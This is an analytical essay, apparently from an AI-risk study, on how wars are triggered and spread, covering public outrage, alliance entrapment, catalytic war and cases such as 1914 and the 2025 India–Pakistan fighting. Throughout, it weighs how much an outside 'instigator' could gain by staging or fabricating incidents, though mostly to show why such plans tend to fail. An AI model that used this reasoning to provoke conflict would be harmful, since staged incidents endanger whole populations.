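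Todd Hall uses this case in *On Provocation* (2017) to explain how outrage leads governments to act rashly. He distinguishes personal outrage (roughly, what leaders feel), performative outrage (what they display) and popular outrage (what the public feels). Each creates strong but temporary pressure to retaliate and can reinforce the others, and people with their own motives can amplify them.

But outrage alone probably did not cause the war. French opinion was inflamed before the dispatch appeared, and the foreign minister, the duc de Gramont, had already threatened Prussia in parliament on 6 July. According to the magazine writer Blaine Taylor, Gramont also told his ambassador that a refusal at Ems would mean immediate war. France therefore had both an insult to answer and a threat it could not easily drop. Even then, war was not certain. According to Real Time History's *Glory & Defeat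 Week 1* (2021), French ministers initially accepted the idea of a conference on 14 July, before the pressure to mobilise grew.

Bismarck may not have been fully in control either. Historians still disagree about whether he backed the candidacy to start a war. Radax (2011), in *Die Kraft des Taktischen*, argues that the plan became public too early, that France reacted more fiercely than Bismarck expected, and that the prince's withdrawal threatened Prussia with a humiliating defeat. On this reading, Bismarck edited the telegram to escape the results of his own mistakes. He describes that evening in his memoirs, but *Bismarck Remembers the Evening the Ems Dispatch Was Edited* advises readers to treat them with some skepticism.

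An outsider would find it hard to repeat what Bismarck did. If an outsider had forged the same text, the king could have corrected it with a single message to Paris.

### How long the pressure lasts

Audience costs start at zero and grow as a confrontation continues. If Hall is right, public anger is instead strongest at the beginning and then fades, so a leader who can wait should find it easier to hold back.

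Brief public anger can have a lasting effect if it prompts a leader to make a threat. Suppose war is worth 0.15 to a soft B's leader, and accepting the smaller share is normally worth 0.25. An incident then adds a political penalty of 0.2 for accepting, which halves every week. On the first day, accepting is worth only 0.05, so the leader prefers war. Two weeks later it is worth 0.2, and the leader keeps the peace. But if the leader has meanwhile made a public threat that carries a penalty of 0.12 for abandoning it, accepting is worth only 0.13 even after the anger has gone, and the leader still prefers war.

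There is little evidence on how long public anger lasts. Dafoe and colleagues questioned people straight after they had read about the incident. The Iran hostage crisis suggests that anger can grow if the offence continues. In November 1979, soon after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran, 65% of Americans disapproved of a rescue attempt. President Carter's approval rating almost doubled, to 61%, by early December. By March 1980, 60% of Americans wanted stronger action, and the public was evenly divided over whether to do whatever was necessary, including using force.

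This anger changed policy. According to Snyder and Borghard, it helped push Carter into public threats he was reluctant to carry out. In April he broke off relations with Iran and ordered a rescue mission, which failed. He still did not go to war, which shows that a leader can resist months of public pressure to use force. But his restraint contributed to his defeat that November, which shows why many leaders would not want to follow his example.

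### How leaders defuse anger

Leaders can reduce the pressure by delaying until public anger fades, or by retaliating in a way that requires little sacrifice, as the United States did when it boycotted the Moscow Olympics after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. They can also say that the enemy's act was not the kind they had warned against, or that a neutral party has asked them to stop.

Quek and Johnston (2018), in *Can China Back Down?*, tested ways to make a retreat more acceptable to the Chinese public, using a 2015 survey experiment in China about an imaginary conflict with Japan. The results suggest that Chinese leaders could threaten economic sanctions instead of force, appeal to China's identity as a peaceful country, accept United Nations mediation, or stress what a war would do to the economy. American military threats could make it harder for China to back down. For similar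 reasons, Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* recommends that governments in the region consider Chinese public opinion when they design crisis-control mechanisms.

Leaders can also make it harder for themselves to back down. In *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) combined two survey experiments with a study of reactions to American naval patrols in the South China Sea. When Chinese leaders invoked a foreign provocation, whether real, exaggerated or remembered, the public disapproved more if they then failed to act firmly. A government that plays an incident down therefore keeps more freedom to back down than one that uses it to rally support.

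The other side can help by apologising. Dafoe and colleagues list several incidents after which a public and costly apology reduced tension, including Japan's sinking of the American gunboat *Panay* in 1937 and NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. An apology lets the injured government claim that it has defended the nation's honour without retaliating.

Secrecy can prevent public anger. The political scientist Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that rivals sometimes help hide each other's military actions to keep a war limited. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones in aircraft with Chinese or North Korean markings. American intelligence knew this, but officials kept quiet, partly because they feared the public would demand retaliation against the Soviet Union. Concessions can be secret too. Kennedy helped end the Cuban missile crisis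 by privately promising to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

Secrecy works only while everyone who knows has a reason to stay silent. An outsider who exposed such an incident could end the secrecy without inventing anything. Both governments could still play the news down, but they would have to do so in public.

### When inflamed opinion could tip a decision

Public anger is most likely to matter when a leader already wants to fight but lacks support. In 1788 Sweden's king, who wanted a war with Russia, staged a Russian attack on a Swedish town, after which parliament agreed to support the war. An outsider who angered the public in such a country might give the leader the support he lacked, but could not create his motive for war. Leaders who only slightly prefer peace might also give in to public anger, especially if they must respond before it fades.

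Political opponents can matter as much as the public. According to Kenneth Schultz's research, which Snyder and Borghard discuss, democratic leaders seldom commit to a threat unless the opposition supports the policy. In 1956 the Labour Party opposed the use of force over Suez, and film of a huge anti-war rally in London encouraged Nasser. If an incident angers only a government's existing hawks, the leader can hold back with the opposition's support. If the opposition is even more hawkish than the government, as Kennedy's was over Cuba, restraint is politically riskier.

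Leaders can also act against public opinion. Only 31% of Americans supported intervention in Haiti in 1994, but President Clinton threatened to invade and sent the forces to do it. A leader who will risk going against the public to use force may also risk it to avoid a ruinous war.

For a provocateur, a fabricated incident would have one advantage over a real one, because the accused government could not apologise for something it had not done. If it denied responsibility, an angry public might take the denial as a second insult. But it could also offer condolences, open its records or propose a joint investigation. If the investigation exposed the fabrication, the injured side's leader would have new information to justify backing down, and the public might turn its anger on whoever had deceived it.

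## Alliances and the widening of local conflicts

An instigator might find it easier to start a fight between two small states than between two great powers, and hope that the small states' allies would then join in. Entrapment occurs when an ally joins a fight over interests it does not share. Governments know this risk and weigh it against the risk that their own allies will desert them.

### Abandonment and entrapment

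Glenn Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, describes a security dilemma between allies. A state that backs its ally firmly keeps the ally's loyalty but may have to fight in the ally's quarrels, while holding back lowers that risk but gives the ally a reason to leave. The opponent may also see firm support as a threat and weak support as an opportunity.

France faced this choice before the First World War. Russia had given it only tepid support against Germany in the Moroccan crisis of 1911, and French leaders afterwards feared abandonment more than entrapment. Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder write in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990) that some French officials even hoped any war would begin in the Balkans, because Russia would then be sure to take part. When Austria mobilised part of its army in November 1912 to restrain Serbia, France seems to have wanted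 Russian military measures more than Russia did. Russia's military stocks were too low for a war, so it took only minor precautions.

### When allies follow and when they hang back

Kenneth Waltz argued that in a balance among several great powers, states are tempted into two opposite errors. In chain-ganging, a state follows a reckless ally into war because the ally's defeat would leave it exposed. In buck-passing, each state leaves the fighting to others, so nobody stops an aggressor in time. Waltz did not explain when to expect each error, and Christensen and Snyder start from that gap.

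Christensen and Snyder argue that whether leaders rush to help a threatened ally depends on whether they believe attack has the advantage. Leaders who expect quick conquests must help at once or lose the ally, but they can wait while the other states exhaust themselves if they expect defenders to hold out.

Suppose a state would lose 0.2 by joining a war and 0.6 if its ally fell. If attack has the advantage, the ally might have an 80% chance of falling alone but only a 30% chance with help. Joining then prevents an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the state fights. If defence has the advantage and those chances are 20% and 5%, joining prevents an expected loss of only 0.09, so the state stays out. A superpower that would lose just 0.1 if a small ally fell should stay out in both cases. This is why Christensen and Snyder expect neither chain-ganging nor buck-passing when there are only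 two great powers, though they admit that Cold War leaders sometimes acted as if small allies mattered more.

In their account, belief in the advantage of attack explains why the powers followed one another into war in 1914, and belief in the advantage of defence explains why they passed the buck in 1938 and 1939. Before the 1914 war, German planners thought that France would easily overrun Germany's western defences while the German army was fighting Russia, so they planned to defeat France first. This plan meant that any war in Eastern Europe would spread to the west at once.

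Christensen and Snyder built the theory to explain these two cases, so the cases are a weak test of it. Historians now also dispute whether German planners expected a quick victory. Christensen and Snyder think leaders misjudged the military balance before both wars, so anyone predicting whether a local war would spread would need to know what each ally's generals believed.

### Catalytic war

Cold War strategists worried about catalytic war, in which a third party sets off a war between two nuclear powers, perhaps through an attack that one blames on the other. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) raises a similar worry about autonomous weapons. If two nuclear-armed states were already fighting a limited conventional war, a third party might hack one side's weapons and use them to widen the war. The danger would be greater if leaders had little experience with the weapons and little time to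 decide. The state that had lost control could say so, but its enemy would have reason to doubt it. The third party in this scenario would be widening an existing war, which is easier than starting one.

Scholars also use "catalytic" for a nuclear strategy meant to bring in a patron. South Africa adopted one in 1978, while it was fighting in Angola and feared that the Soviet Union would send more troops and weapons there. Mark Bell's *Apartheid and Aggression* reconstructs the plan from interviews and declassified documents. In the first stage, South Africa would keep others guessing about whether it had nuclear weapons. If the war began to threaten the state's survival, South Africa would privately tell the United States and Britain that it had them. Washington did not want another openly nuclear state, so it might offer help to prevent a test. If no help came, South Africa would explode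 one device underground and, if necessary, another over the ocean.

This plan had advantages that an outside instigator would lack. By late 1979 South Africa had a device it could test. It had watched how Washington treated other new nuclear states, and it needed only one patron to respond. But André Buys, who later chaired the working group on nuclear strategy at the state arms agency, said threatening a test "might not work", which is why the plan had a further stage. David Steward, a former ambassador, called the idea that the weapons could provide political leverage "completely cock-eyed". Bell treats such dismissals with caution, because former officials have reasons to deny that the programme had a purpose. South Africa never carried out the later stages, so nobody knows whether the United States would have stepped in.

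### How often allies are drawn in

The best-known count of entrapment concerns the United States, which has signed defence pacts with more than 60 countries since the Second World War. In *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, Beckley (2015) examined 188 disputes between 1948 and 2010 in which the United States threatened, displayed or used force, or was the target. He found some evidence that an alliance had drawn the United States into 18 of them. These 18 disputes belonged to five conflicts: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. Beckley found that the United States also had other important motives in these conflicts. In at least four cases allies kept the United States from escalating, and in another seven it broke a commitment, restrained an ally or did both.

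Lind (2016), in *Article Review 52*, objects that Beckley closely examined only the 18 disputes that already looked suspicious. The other 170 include the Korean War, when American officials argued that staying out would damage American standing with Western Europe and Japan. They also include the Cuban missile crisis, when Kennedy's government feared that inaction would destroy its credibility over Berlin. In Vietnam, American leaders said they were fighting partly to reassure allies, even though those allies wanted them to stay out. Beckley calls this self-entrapment, but Lind thinks it is exactly how alliances draw states into wars.

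Lind also identifies a bias in the other direction, since a list of disputes that the United States took part in leaves out every allied war it avoided and so may understate how well states escape entrapment. Most of the period also had only two superpowers, a condition under which Christensen and Snyder would expect the least chain-ganging.

A RAND review by Priebe, Rooney and colleagues (2021), *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?*, takes a position between these two views. It concludes that concern for reputation or for allies' interests contributed to American involvement in Korea, Vietnam and Libya and in two Taiwan Strait crises, but was never the only cause. Yet scholars have found no war in which the United States fought for an ally or partner that took risks because it counted on American support. On this evidence, a reckless small state is a poor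 means of starting a great-power war. A patron's concern for its reputation is more dangerous, but its effect depends on what the patron's leaders think their reputation requires, and even allies may misjudge that.

### Ways out of a treaty

Tongfi Kim argues in a 2011 article that alliances seldom entrap states because states write treaties that limit their obligations. The Triple Alliance of 1882 required Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy to help one another only against an unprovoked attack, and each could judge for itself whether an ally had provoked the enemy. The American treaty with Taiwan in the 1950s promised action in line with each country's "constitutional processes", which allowed Congress to refuse. In 2020 Russia declined to fight for Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh because their treaty covered only Armenia's own territory. Governments can also decide that an incident is too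 minor to count as an attack, as NATO members have done with Russian incursions.

These clauses create a difficulty for anyone who stages a provocation, because an incident that makes a small state look like the aggressor gives its patron a reason to stay out.

Informal commitments have no such clauses. In October 1853 the Ottoman Empire declared war on Russia, a stronger enemy, although no treaty obliged Britain to help. Britain sent its fleet into the Black Sea the following January and entered the war in March. This may be a better example of entrapment than any American case, but Britain had its own reasons to keep Russia away from the Turkish Straits.

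Estimates of how often allies honour their commitments vary with the period and the method. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) put the share at about three quarters for wars before 1945. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) put it at about half between 1816 and 2003, and 22% after 1945. A plan that counts on an ally to fight could therefore fail even where a treaty applies.

Alliances also affect whether a local war begins. *Unpacking Alliances* (Benson, 2011) sorts alliances from 1816 to 2000 by their purpose and by what triggers the duty to help. The most dangerous ones aimed to change the existing order and promised support in any war, like the Pact of Steel between Germany and Italy in 1939. A member of such an alliance was about 3.5 times as likely to start a conflict with the alliance's target. But states that already plan to fight have reason to sign such pacts, so the pacts themselves probably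 have a smaller effect.

Only about a tenth of military alliances were of this kind. Alliances that promised help only if a member was attacked made an attack on that member 18% less likely, which would reduce a 1% chance to 0.82%. Small states with such a promise from a major power were unlikely to suffer a violent attack. Alliances that allowed members to strike first in self-defence could make violent conflict more likely. Even defensive alliances may have a drawback that these figures don't measure. According to the political scientist John Vasquez, whom Benson cites, alliances often lead rivals to form their own, so more states could be drawn into any later war.

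### Multiplying the steps

In August 2026 Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, set out the path from a local war to a great-power war as a product:

rate of local wars × rate of great-power involvement × rate of escalation × (1 − rate of de-escalation).

Involvement here means that great powers back opposite sides. The paper assesses only whether AI might raise or lower each term, not the size of the terms, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an incident has a 10% chance of starting a local war. If war starts, great powers back opposite sides 30% of the time. Their involvement creates serious pressure to escalate 20% of the time, and leaders fail to defuse that pressure 20% of the time. The chance that the incident leads to a great-power war is then 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12%, or about one in 830.

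During the Cold War the superpowers backed opposite sides in dozens of local wars but never went to war with each other. Kempkey and colleagues warn that this was because leaders managed the risk, not because the risk was low. If great powers took opposite sides in 60% of local wars and half of those cases became dangerous, the chance of a local war leading to a great-power war would be 0.6% if leaders defused 98% of the dangerous cases, and 6% if they defused 80%.

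The paper attributes the Cold War's good record to several safeguards. Governments had direct channels of communication and hours to decide, patrons were somewhat detached from the forces they backed, and both sides recognised certain nuclear limits. AI could weaken these safeguards if autonomous weapons hit the wrong target or disinformation confuses crisis talks, but it could also improve early warning. On balance, the paper considers it somewhat likely that AI will raise the risk from this path, though the increase may be small.

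Some of the evidence for constant danger is indirect. American warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, but these are evidence about warning systems rather than local wars. Paul Huth's study is more relevant. It covers 58 cases in which great powers had committed themselves to defending an ally, and the adversary escalated anyway in 41% of them. The absence of a superpower war doesn't settle the matter either. If there were 40 local conflicts with equal and independent risks, that absence would be compatible with a risk of up to about 7% in each. It also doesn't extend to other major powers, since American and Chinese armies fought each other for more than two years in Korea.

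A long plan can easily fail even when each step is fairly likely to succeed. A plan with five steps that each succeed 80% of the time will succeed only 33% of the time, and each step would need to succeed 87% of the time to give the plan even odds. Errors in estimating these probabilities also multiply. An instigator who thinks each of four governments has a 60% chance of reacting as hoped, when the true figure is 40%, expects to succeed 13% of the time but will succeed less than 3% of the time.

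Multiplying the chances of each step is correct only if each figure is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. Separate averages can badly mislead when the same pressure acts on every government. Suppose that each of four steps has a 10% chance in an ordinary year and a 70% chance in a tense year, and that nine years in ten are ordinary. The average for each step is 16%, and multiplying the four averages gives 0.07%. The true average risk of all four steps happening is 2.4%, almost 37 times as high, and in a tense year it is 24%.

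The conditions for chain-ganging make allies' decisions to fight depend on one another. If several allies all believe that attack has the advantage, one government's decision to fight makes the others much more likely to fight. Short deadlines, or a false report that several governments believe, could have a similar effect. An instigator would gain most from such a moment but would have to recognise it, and the governments would have more reason to be on guard.

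Steps can also work against each other. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that a great power may try harder to keep its role deniable as it becomes more deeply involved, which helps to prevent escalation. From 2014 to 2022 Russia fought in the Donbas region of Ukraine largely through local forces, and its confrontation with NATO grew much worse only when Russia invaded openly.

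## Triggering events and underlying causes

Historians can usually name the event that set off a war, such as a murder, an insult or a raid, but it is harder to judge how much that event contributed. It affected little more than the timing if the two governments would soon have fought anyway. But if they would otherwise have stayed at peace, the event was a cause in its own right, and someone who could produce such events might be able to start wars.

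### Pretexts, catalysts and sparks

A triggering event is a pretext if leaders have already decided to fight and only need an excuse. It is a catalyst if it changes leaders' beliefs, or the politics around them, so that they choose a war they would otherwise have avoided. It is a spark if the situation was already so dangerous that any similar event would have had the same result.

Telling a triggering event from an underlying cause means asking what would have happened without the event. Lebow (2009) argues that historians cannot avoid such questions, because saying that an event caused a war implies that, other things being equal, there would have been no war without it.

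| Role | What would have happened without the event | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Pretext | Leaders would have found or invented another excuse | Decisions or orders that predate the event |
| Catalyst | Leaders would have kept to a more cautious policy | A change of mind, or of who has influence, that the event explains |
| Spark | A similar event would soon have set off the same fighting | Frequent events of this kind, and tension that lasts for years |

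Hitler had already decided to invade Poland when SS men staged a Polish attack on a German radio station in August 1939, so the attack was a pretext. The Viet Cong raid on an American barracks at Pleiku in February 1965 was probably also a pretext. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, used it to urge President Johnson to begin sustained bombing of North Vietnam, and later remarked that "Pleikus are streetcars", meaning that another such incident would always come along.

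An event can trigger a war and also build support for it. In 1739 Britain went to war with Spain after a sea captain, Jenkins, brought his severed ear to Parliament and blamed Spanish coastguards. William Thompson, a contributor to Goertz and Levy's *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies* (2005), doubts that Britain would have stayed at peace if Jenkins had not lost his ear, since some British leaders wanted to expand in the Caribbean. But the incident also roused support for a war that the government had been trying to avoid.

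Goertz and Levy suggest that people give the most weight to the rarer cause. When a smoker lights a match and a gas leak makes the house explode, people blame the leak, since the smoker has lit thousands of matches without harm. On an oil rig, where gas is often present, people blame the worker who lit a cigarette. The importance of a trigger therefore depends on how often similar events occur and how long the dangerous conditions last.

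### What the assassination changed in 1914

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb, shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and his wife Sophie in Sarajevo. An accomplice had thrown a grenade at their car that morning and missed. The car later stopped in front of Princip only because the procession had taken a wrong turn.

In his chapter of the same book, Lebow argues that the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand was a catalyst. The archduke had been the most influential opponent of war in Vienna. He believed that an attack on Serbia would bring in Russia and that the army was not ready. He also needed peace to reform the empire once he came to the throne. In June the foreign minister, Leopold Berchtold, had begun a diplomatic campaign to strengthen Austria's position in the Balkans, with no talk of war. After the murders, he and Emperor Franz Josef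 concluded that a weak response would encourage the empire's enemies at home and abroad.

The historian Samuel Williamson asks what would have happened if Princip had killed Oskar Potiorek, the governor of Bosnia, instead of Franz Ferdinand. Potiorek favoured war, so his death would have weakened the war party. Franz Ferdinand and the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, disliked each other, but both would have argued for restraint. Lebow thinks the emperor would probably have listened.

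The murders also mattered in Berlin, where Kaiser Wilhelm had lost a friend and Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg now had a cause he could present to the public as just. Bethmann would not risk war without the support of the Social Democrats, who had the largest working-class following in Europe. In February 1913 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, had discouraged Austria from attacking Serbia because Germans would not back a war Austria had provoked against a seemingly conciliatory opponent. After Sarajevo, Austria looked like the victim, and when Russia mobilised, Germany could claim to be a victim too.

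Neither the kaiser nor the chancellor wanted to be responsible for starting a European war. In early July, Austria asked only for support if Russia intervened, and both men expected Russia to give way. They could therefore approach war in small steps and blame others at the end. Lebow counts six changes of this kind and thinks all were probably necessary. So precise a claim is hard to confirm from a single case, but at least the change in Vienna's policy is clear.

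### How a Balkan quarrel spread

After Germany promised its support, Austria sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war on 28 July. Russia had objected when Austria annexed Bosnia in 1908 but backed down the following year, and its leaders feared that another retreat would end its standing as a great power. The foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, first pressed for a partial mobilisation against Austria. According to Levy, he would not have done so if he had expected it to lead to a general war. But Russian generals warned that a partial mobilisation would disrupt a full one, and the tsar ordered full mobilisation on 30 July.

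Germany planned to defeat France before Russia was ready, so each day of Russian preparation left it less time to do so. German mobilisation led almost directly to an attack through Belgium. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France two days later, and the invasion of Belgium brought Britain into the war on 4 August. Levy argues that German leaders would not have supported Austria's attack on Serbia if they had expected Britain to fight from the start.

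Attempts at deterrence made war more likely. France had paid for Russian railways, hoping that fear of a two-front war would restrain Germany. Instead, the railways led German generals to conclude that they had to fight soon. Russia likewise meant its partial mobilisation as a warning, but this increased the pressure on Germany to act.

Earlier Balkan crises had given the same governments several opportunities to fight. In 1909 Russia was still recovering from its defeat by Japan and the revolution of 1905, and it accepted the annexation of Bosnia. During and after the Balkan Wars, Austria considered attacking Serbia in December 1912, in the spring of 1913 and that October, but held back each time, and Germany supported diplomatic settlements. Only in 1914 were Austria, Germany and Russia all willing to risk war at the same time. These crises are evidence against the idea that any trigger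 would have started a war, though the powers' fears had also grown by 1914.

### Would the war have come anyway?

The historian F. H. Hinsley thought that if Sarajevo had not led to a great war, another crisis soon would have. Lebow replies that the danger would have lasted only about two more years. By 1917 Russia's new railways would have made Germany's war plan unworkable, and German generals might have had to adopt a defensive one. After Franz Josef died in 1916, Franz Ferdinand's plans to weaken Hungary could have kept Austria too busy at home to attack Serbia. Russia might also have had its revolution without a war.

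Levy accepts most of this but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks German leaders, who could see that their chance of victory was disappearing, would have found another reason to fight before it was gone. Thompson adds that the rivalries of the period kept producing crises, so historians should not treat the assassination as bad luck unrelated to those rivalries.

Serious crises arose in roughly half of the years between 1905 and 1913. At that rate, if any serious crisis is enough to start a war and the danger lasts three years, the chance of war is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. If only one crisis in five has the features Lebow considers necessary, the yearly chance falls to 10%, and if the danger lasts two years, the chance of war is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If Levy is right that Germany would have created its own opportunity, the 10% yearly figure is too low.

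Levy's argument is convincing for the German generals, who had wanted a war for years, but less so for the civilian leaders, who had rejected the generals' requests in 1905 and 1912. The civilians needed to look like the injured party, so a crisis of Germany's own making would have served them badly. Even without Princip, there was a serious danger of a European war within a few years, but the war of August 1914 probably depended on an event very like the assassination.

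### Which disputes become wars

One war cannot show how dangerous particular conditions usually are. *Assessing the Steps to War* (Senese and Vasquez 2005) sets out an explanation that can be tested on many cases. Two states dispute territory, acquire outside allies, confront each other repeatedly and build up their armies, and each of these steps makes war more likely. Senese and Vasquez tested this in *The Steps to War* with data on disputes from 1816 to 2001 and found that the likelihood of war rises significantly as the risk factors combine.

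Vasquez (2012), in *Major Findings on the Steps to War*, reports that a territorial claim makes a militarised dispute more likely even if neither state has yet threatened force. Vasquez and Henehan (2001), in *Territorial Disputes and the Probability of War, 1816-1992*, found that territorial disputes are also more likely to lead to war than disputes over policies or regimes. Proximity alone does not explain this. In a review of Senese and Vasquez's book, Slantchev notes their finding that a shared border makes disputes more common but each one less likely to become a war.

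Most disputes end without war whatever the conditions. In one version of the data that Vasquez used, 102 of 2,034 disputes (about 5%) led to war, and some of those 102 were part of the same war. War is more common when a dispute comes with an arms race. In Susan Sample's 1997 study of 257 major-power disputes, war followed 14 of the 53 that came with an arms race (26%) and 17 of the other 204 (8%), a much smaller gap than Michael Wallace had reported. In newer data on 2,324 confrontations between long-standing rivals, war followed 21% of those that came after a mutual military build-up and 8% of the rest.

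In Sample's data, the odds of war are about four times as high when there is an arms race. If another risk factor independently multiplied the odds by the same amount, the chance of war would rise from 8% with neither factor to 26% with one and 59% with both. The real increase is probably smaller, because states that arm against each other also tend to look for allies.

Slantchev raises the familiar objection that states may take these steps because they already expect a war. *Anticipating War* (2016) finds that states do anticipate war, but describes this as theoretically trivial where they are already in conflict over territory. Slantchev also objects that the theory traces growing hostility without explaining who decides to fight or why.

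Lebow makes a different objection to statistical studies of war. Two states may have strong reasons to fight but stay at peace because no suitable trigger occurs, and researchers will then wrongly count their case as evidence that those conditions don't lead to war. The objection is weaker here because every case in these data already includes a threat, display or use of force. Sample's figures therefore roughly measure what an instigator would want to know, which is how often an incident leads to war. Even among major powers in an arms race, about three in four incidents did not lead to war.

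### Pahalgam and the fighting of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, nearly all of them Hindu tourists, in a meadow near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and called for a neutral investigation. India suspended a treaty on sharing the waters of the Indus, and on the night of 6–7 May it fired missiles at nine sites it described as militant bases in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir. Pakistan said it had shot down several Indian aircraft, and India later admitted some losses. Both sides then used drones, missiles and artillery, and on 10 May they struck each other's military bases before a ceasefire began that afternoon. The death toll was in the low hundreds at most, well below that of a war.

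India did not respond with force to the Mumbai attack of 2008, which killed more than six times as many people as the 2025 attack, so the size of the provocation does not explain why it used force in 2025. Between the two attacks, India had raided militants across the ceasefire line in 2016, after an attack on an army camp, and bombed a site inside Pakistan in 2019, after a suicide bomber killed 40 paramilitary police. Prime Minister Narendra Modi had ordered both operations, so doing nothing in 2025 would have meant abandoning his own policy. Survivors said that the gunmen had picked out non-Muslims, which added to public anger. India could also now hit targets deep in Pakistan without sending pilots across the border.

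The Pahalgam attack looks more like a trigger for India's strikes than a pretext for them. There is no sign that India was planning strikes beforehand, and earlier attacks had drawn similar responses. Further attacks were always likely. Lebow (2025) observes in the introduction to *Why Nations Still Fight* that Pakistan's presidents often cannot control the army, the intelligence services or the country's many militant groups, so any leader would have struggled to prevent such provocations.

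The fighting stopped partly because neither government was trying to take territory. India had said from the first night that it wanted to punish militants and that it had avoided Pakistani military targets. India could claim to have punished the militants, and Pakistan could point to the aircraft it had shot down, so both could stop without admitting defeat. Continuing was also becoming more dangerous, because India had hit an air base near the Pakistani army's headquarters and both countries have nuclear weapons. American officials pressed both sides to stop. President Trump took credit for the ceasefire, but India insists that the two armies arranged it directly.

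The conditions that spread the war in 1914 were also missing. Neither country had a plan that required it to attack a third, and no ally had to fight to keep a partner it could not do without. Neither could expect to destroy the other's nuclear forces by striking first. The conditions were in place for a terrorist attack to trigger a few days of combat, but not a long war.

### How much an engineered trigger could add

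An instigator adds little where conditions are ripe for war and suitable incidents are common. In the calculation for 1914, the chance of war was already 88% if any crisis was enough to trigger it, so an extra crisis could raise it by at most 12 percentage points. In Kashmir, militants have carried out provocations for decades without help from an outsider who wants a war. An extra incident could still do harm by starting a war sooner, especially if Lebow is right that a few more years of peace can remove the reasons for fighting.

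A trigger usually fails to start a war where conditions are not ripe. Lebow cites Scandinavia as a region where war between neighbours has become almost unthinkable. If someone staged a shooting on the Norwegian-Swedish border, the two governments would most likely open a joint police investigation.

An instigator could make the most difference where conditions are dangerous but the right kind of trigger is rare, as in Lebow's account of 1914. But the event would have to produce several particular effects on particular people, so the plan could easily fail even if each effect was likely. The men behind the Sarajevo plot did not foresee its effects. Apis, the Serbian officer who helped to arm the assassins, wanted to strengthen his position against Serbia's civilian government. According to Lebow, Apis did not expect a war and tried to call off the attack.

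Leaders often make mistakes, but an instigator relying on them would have to predict which mistake a government would make. Lebow finds miscalculation in nearly three-quarters of the 88 cases since 1945 in which states used significant force against one another. These are all cases in which leaders did use force, however, and he points out that miscalculation can also keep the peace when leaders overestimate an enemy's strength or resolve.

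## Accidental and inadvertent wars

If wars could begin by accident, an instigator would not have to change any leader's decisions to provoke one. Several historians say that wars never, or almost never, begin this way. Their critics reply that governments have come close to accidental war, above all with nuclear weapons, and that leaders can lose control of a crisis well before they choose war.

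### The case against accidental war

In *The Causes of War*, Geoffrey Blainey concluded that wars are never accidental, although their length and bloodiness often surprise the people who start them. He kept this conclusion in the 2025 edition, according to Lehmann's *The Paradoxes of War*. The military historian Michael Howard also wrote that he had yet to find an accidental war. In his view, states fight less from blind emotion than from their leaders' reasoning about future dangers.

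In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), the historian Marc Trachtenberg doubts that military timetables overwhelmed politics even in July 1914, since the continental governments barely considered the terms of a settlement. Two other contributors, Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker, blame Germany more than Trachtenberg does, but they too think its leaders chose to fight.

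Armed forces normally need permission to start a war. Pottinger and Turpin (2024), in *The Myth of Accidental Wars*, note that before the telegraph, European empires let distant commanders decide whether to fight. During China's Cultural Revolution some army units fought one another, yet Mao authorised the border clashes with India in 1967 and the Soviet Union in 1969. The main modern exception is Japan's seizure of Mukden in 1931. Japanese officers blew up some railway track, blamed the Chinese, and went on to conquer Manchuria without authority from Tokyo. Blainey would not call this an accident, because the officers intended it, but it shows that an army can start a war that no political leader has chosen.

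Leaders also tend to slow down when they see danger. In *Wars Are Not Accidents* (CNAS, 2024), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg cites the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States held off retaliating after Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane.

States can stop even after they have exchanged fire. The Modern War Institute's *The Five Reasons Wars Happen* argues that war is so destructive that states have strong reasons to contain fighting once it has begun. Iran's large missile and drone attack on Israel in April 2024 did not lead to full-scale war. The two countries did fight in June 2025, but that was because Israel decided to attack.

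Pottinger and Turpin, both former White House officials, think a collision between American and Chinese forces might give Beijing a pretext for war but could not cause one. They also think American fear of accidents lets Beijing win concessions by suspending military talks and then restoring them. StratNews Global's *The Greatest Danger in the Taiwan Strait* reports that the analyst Joel Wuthnow takes the opposite view. He warns of a "war of chance" over Taiwan and complains that most war games assume a deliberate Chinese attack.

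The fear of accidental war may itself help to prevent it. Quackenbush points out that many theories of deterrence and bargaining assume that war can begin by accident. Thomas Schelling, for example, argued that when war would ruin both sides, the danger of a crisis getting out of control makes them compromise. If Schelling is right, leaders who believed accidents could never cause a war would have less reason to act cautiously.

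### How leaders can lose control

Alexander George, a political scientist who edited a 1991 collection on inadvertent war, thought restraint in a crisis takes deliberate effort. According to Scheideler, George advised leaders to limit their aims and the force they use, to control even minor military movements, and to leave the opponent a way out. He also advised them to slow military operations and create pauses, so each side has time to understand the other's proposals. By this standard, U Thant should have tried to gain time with Nasser in 1967.

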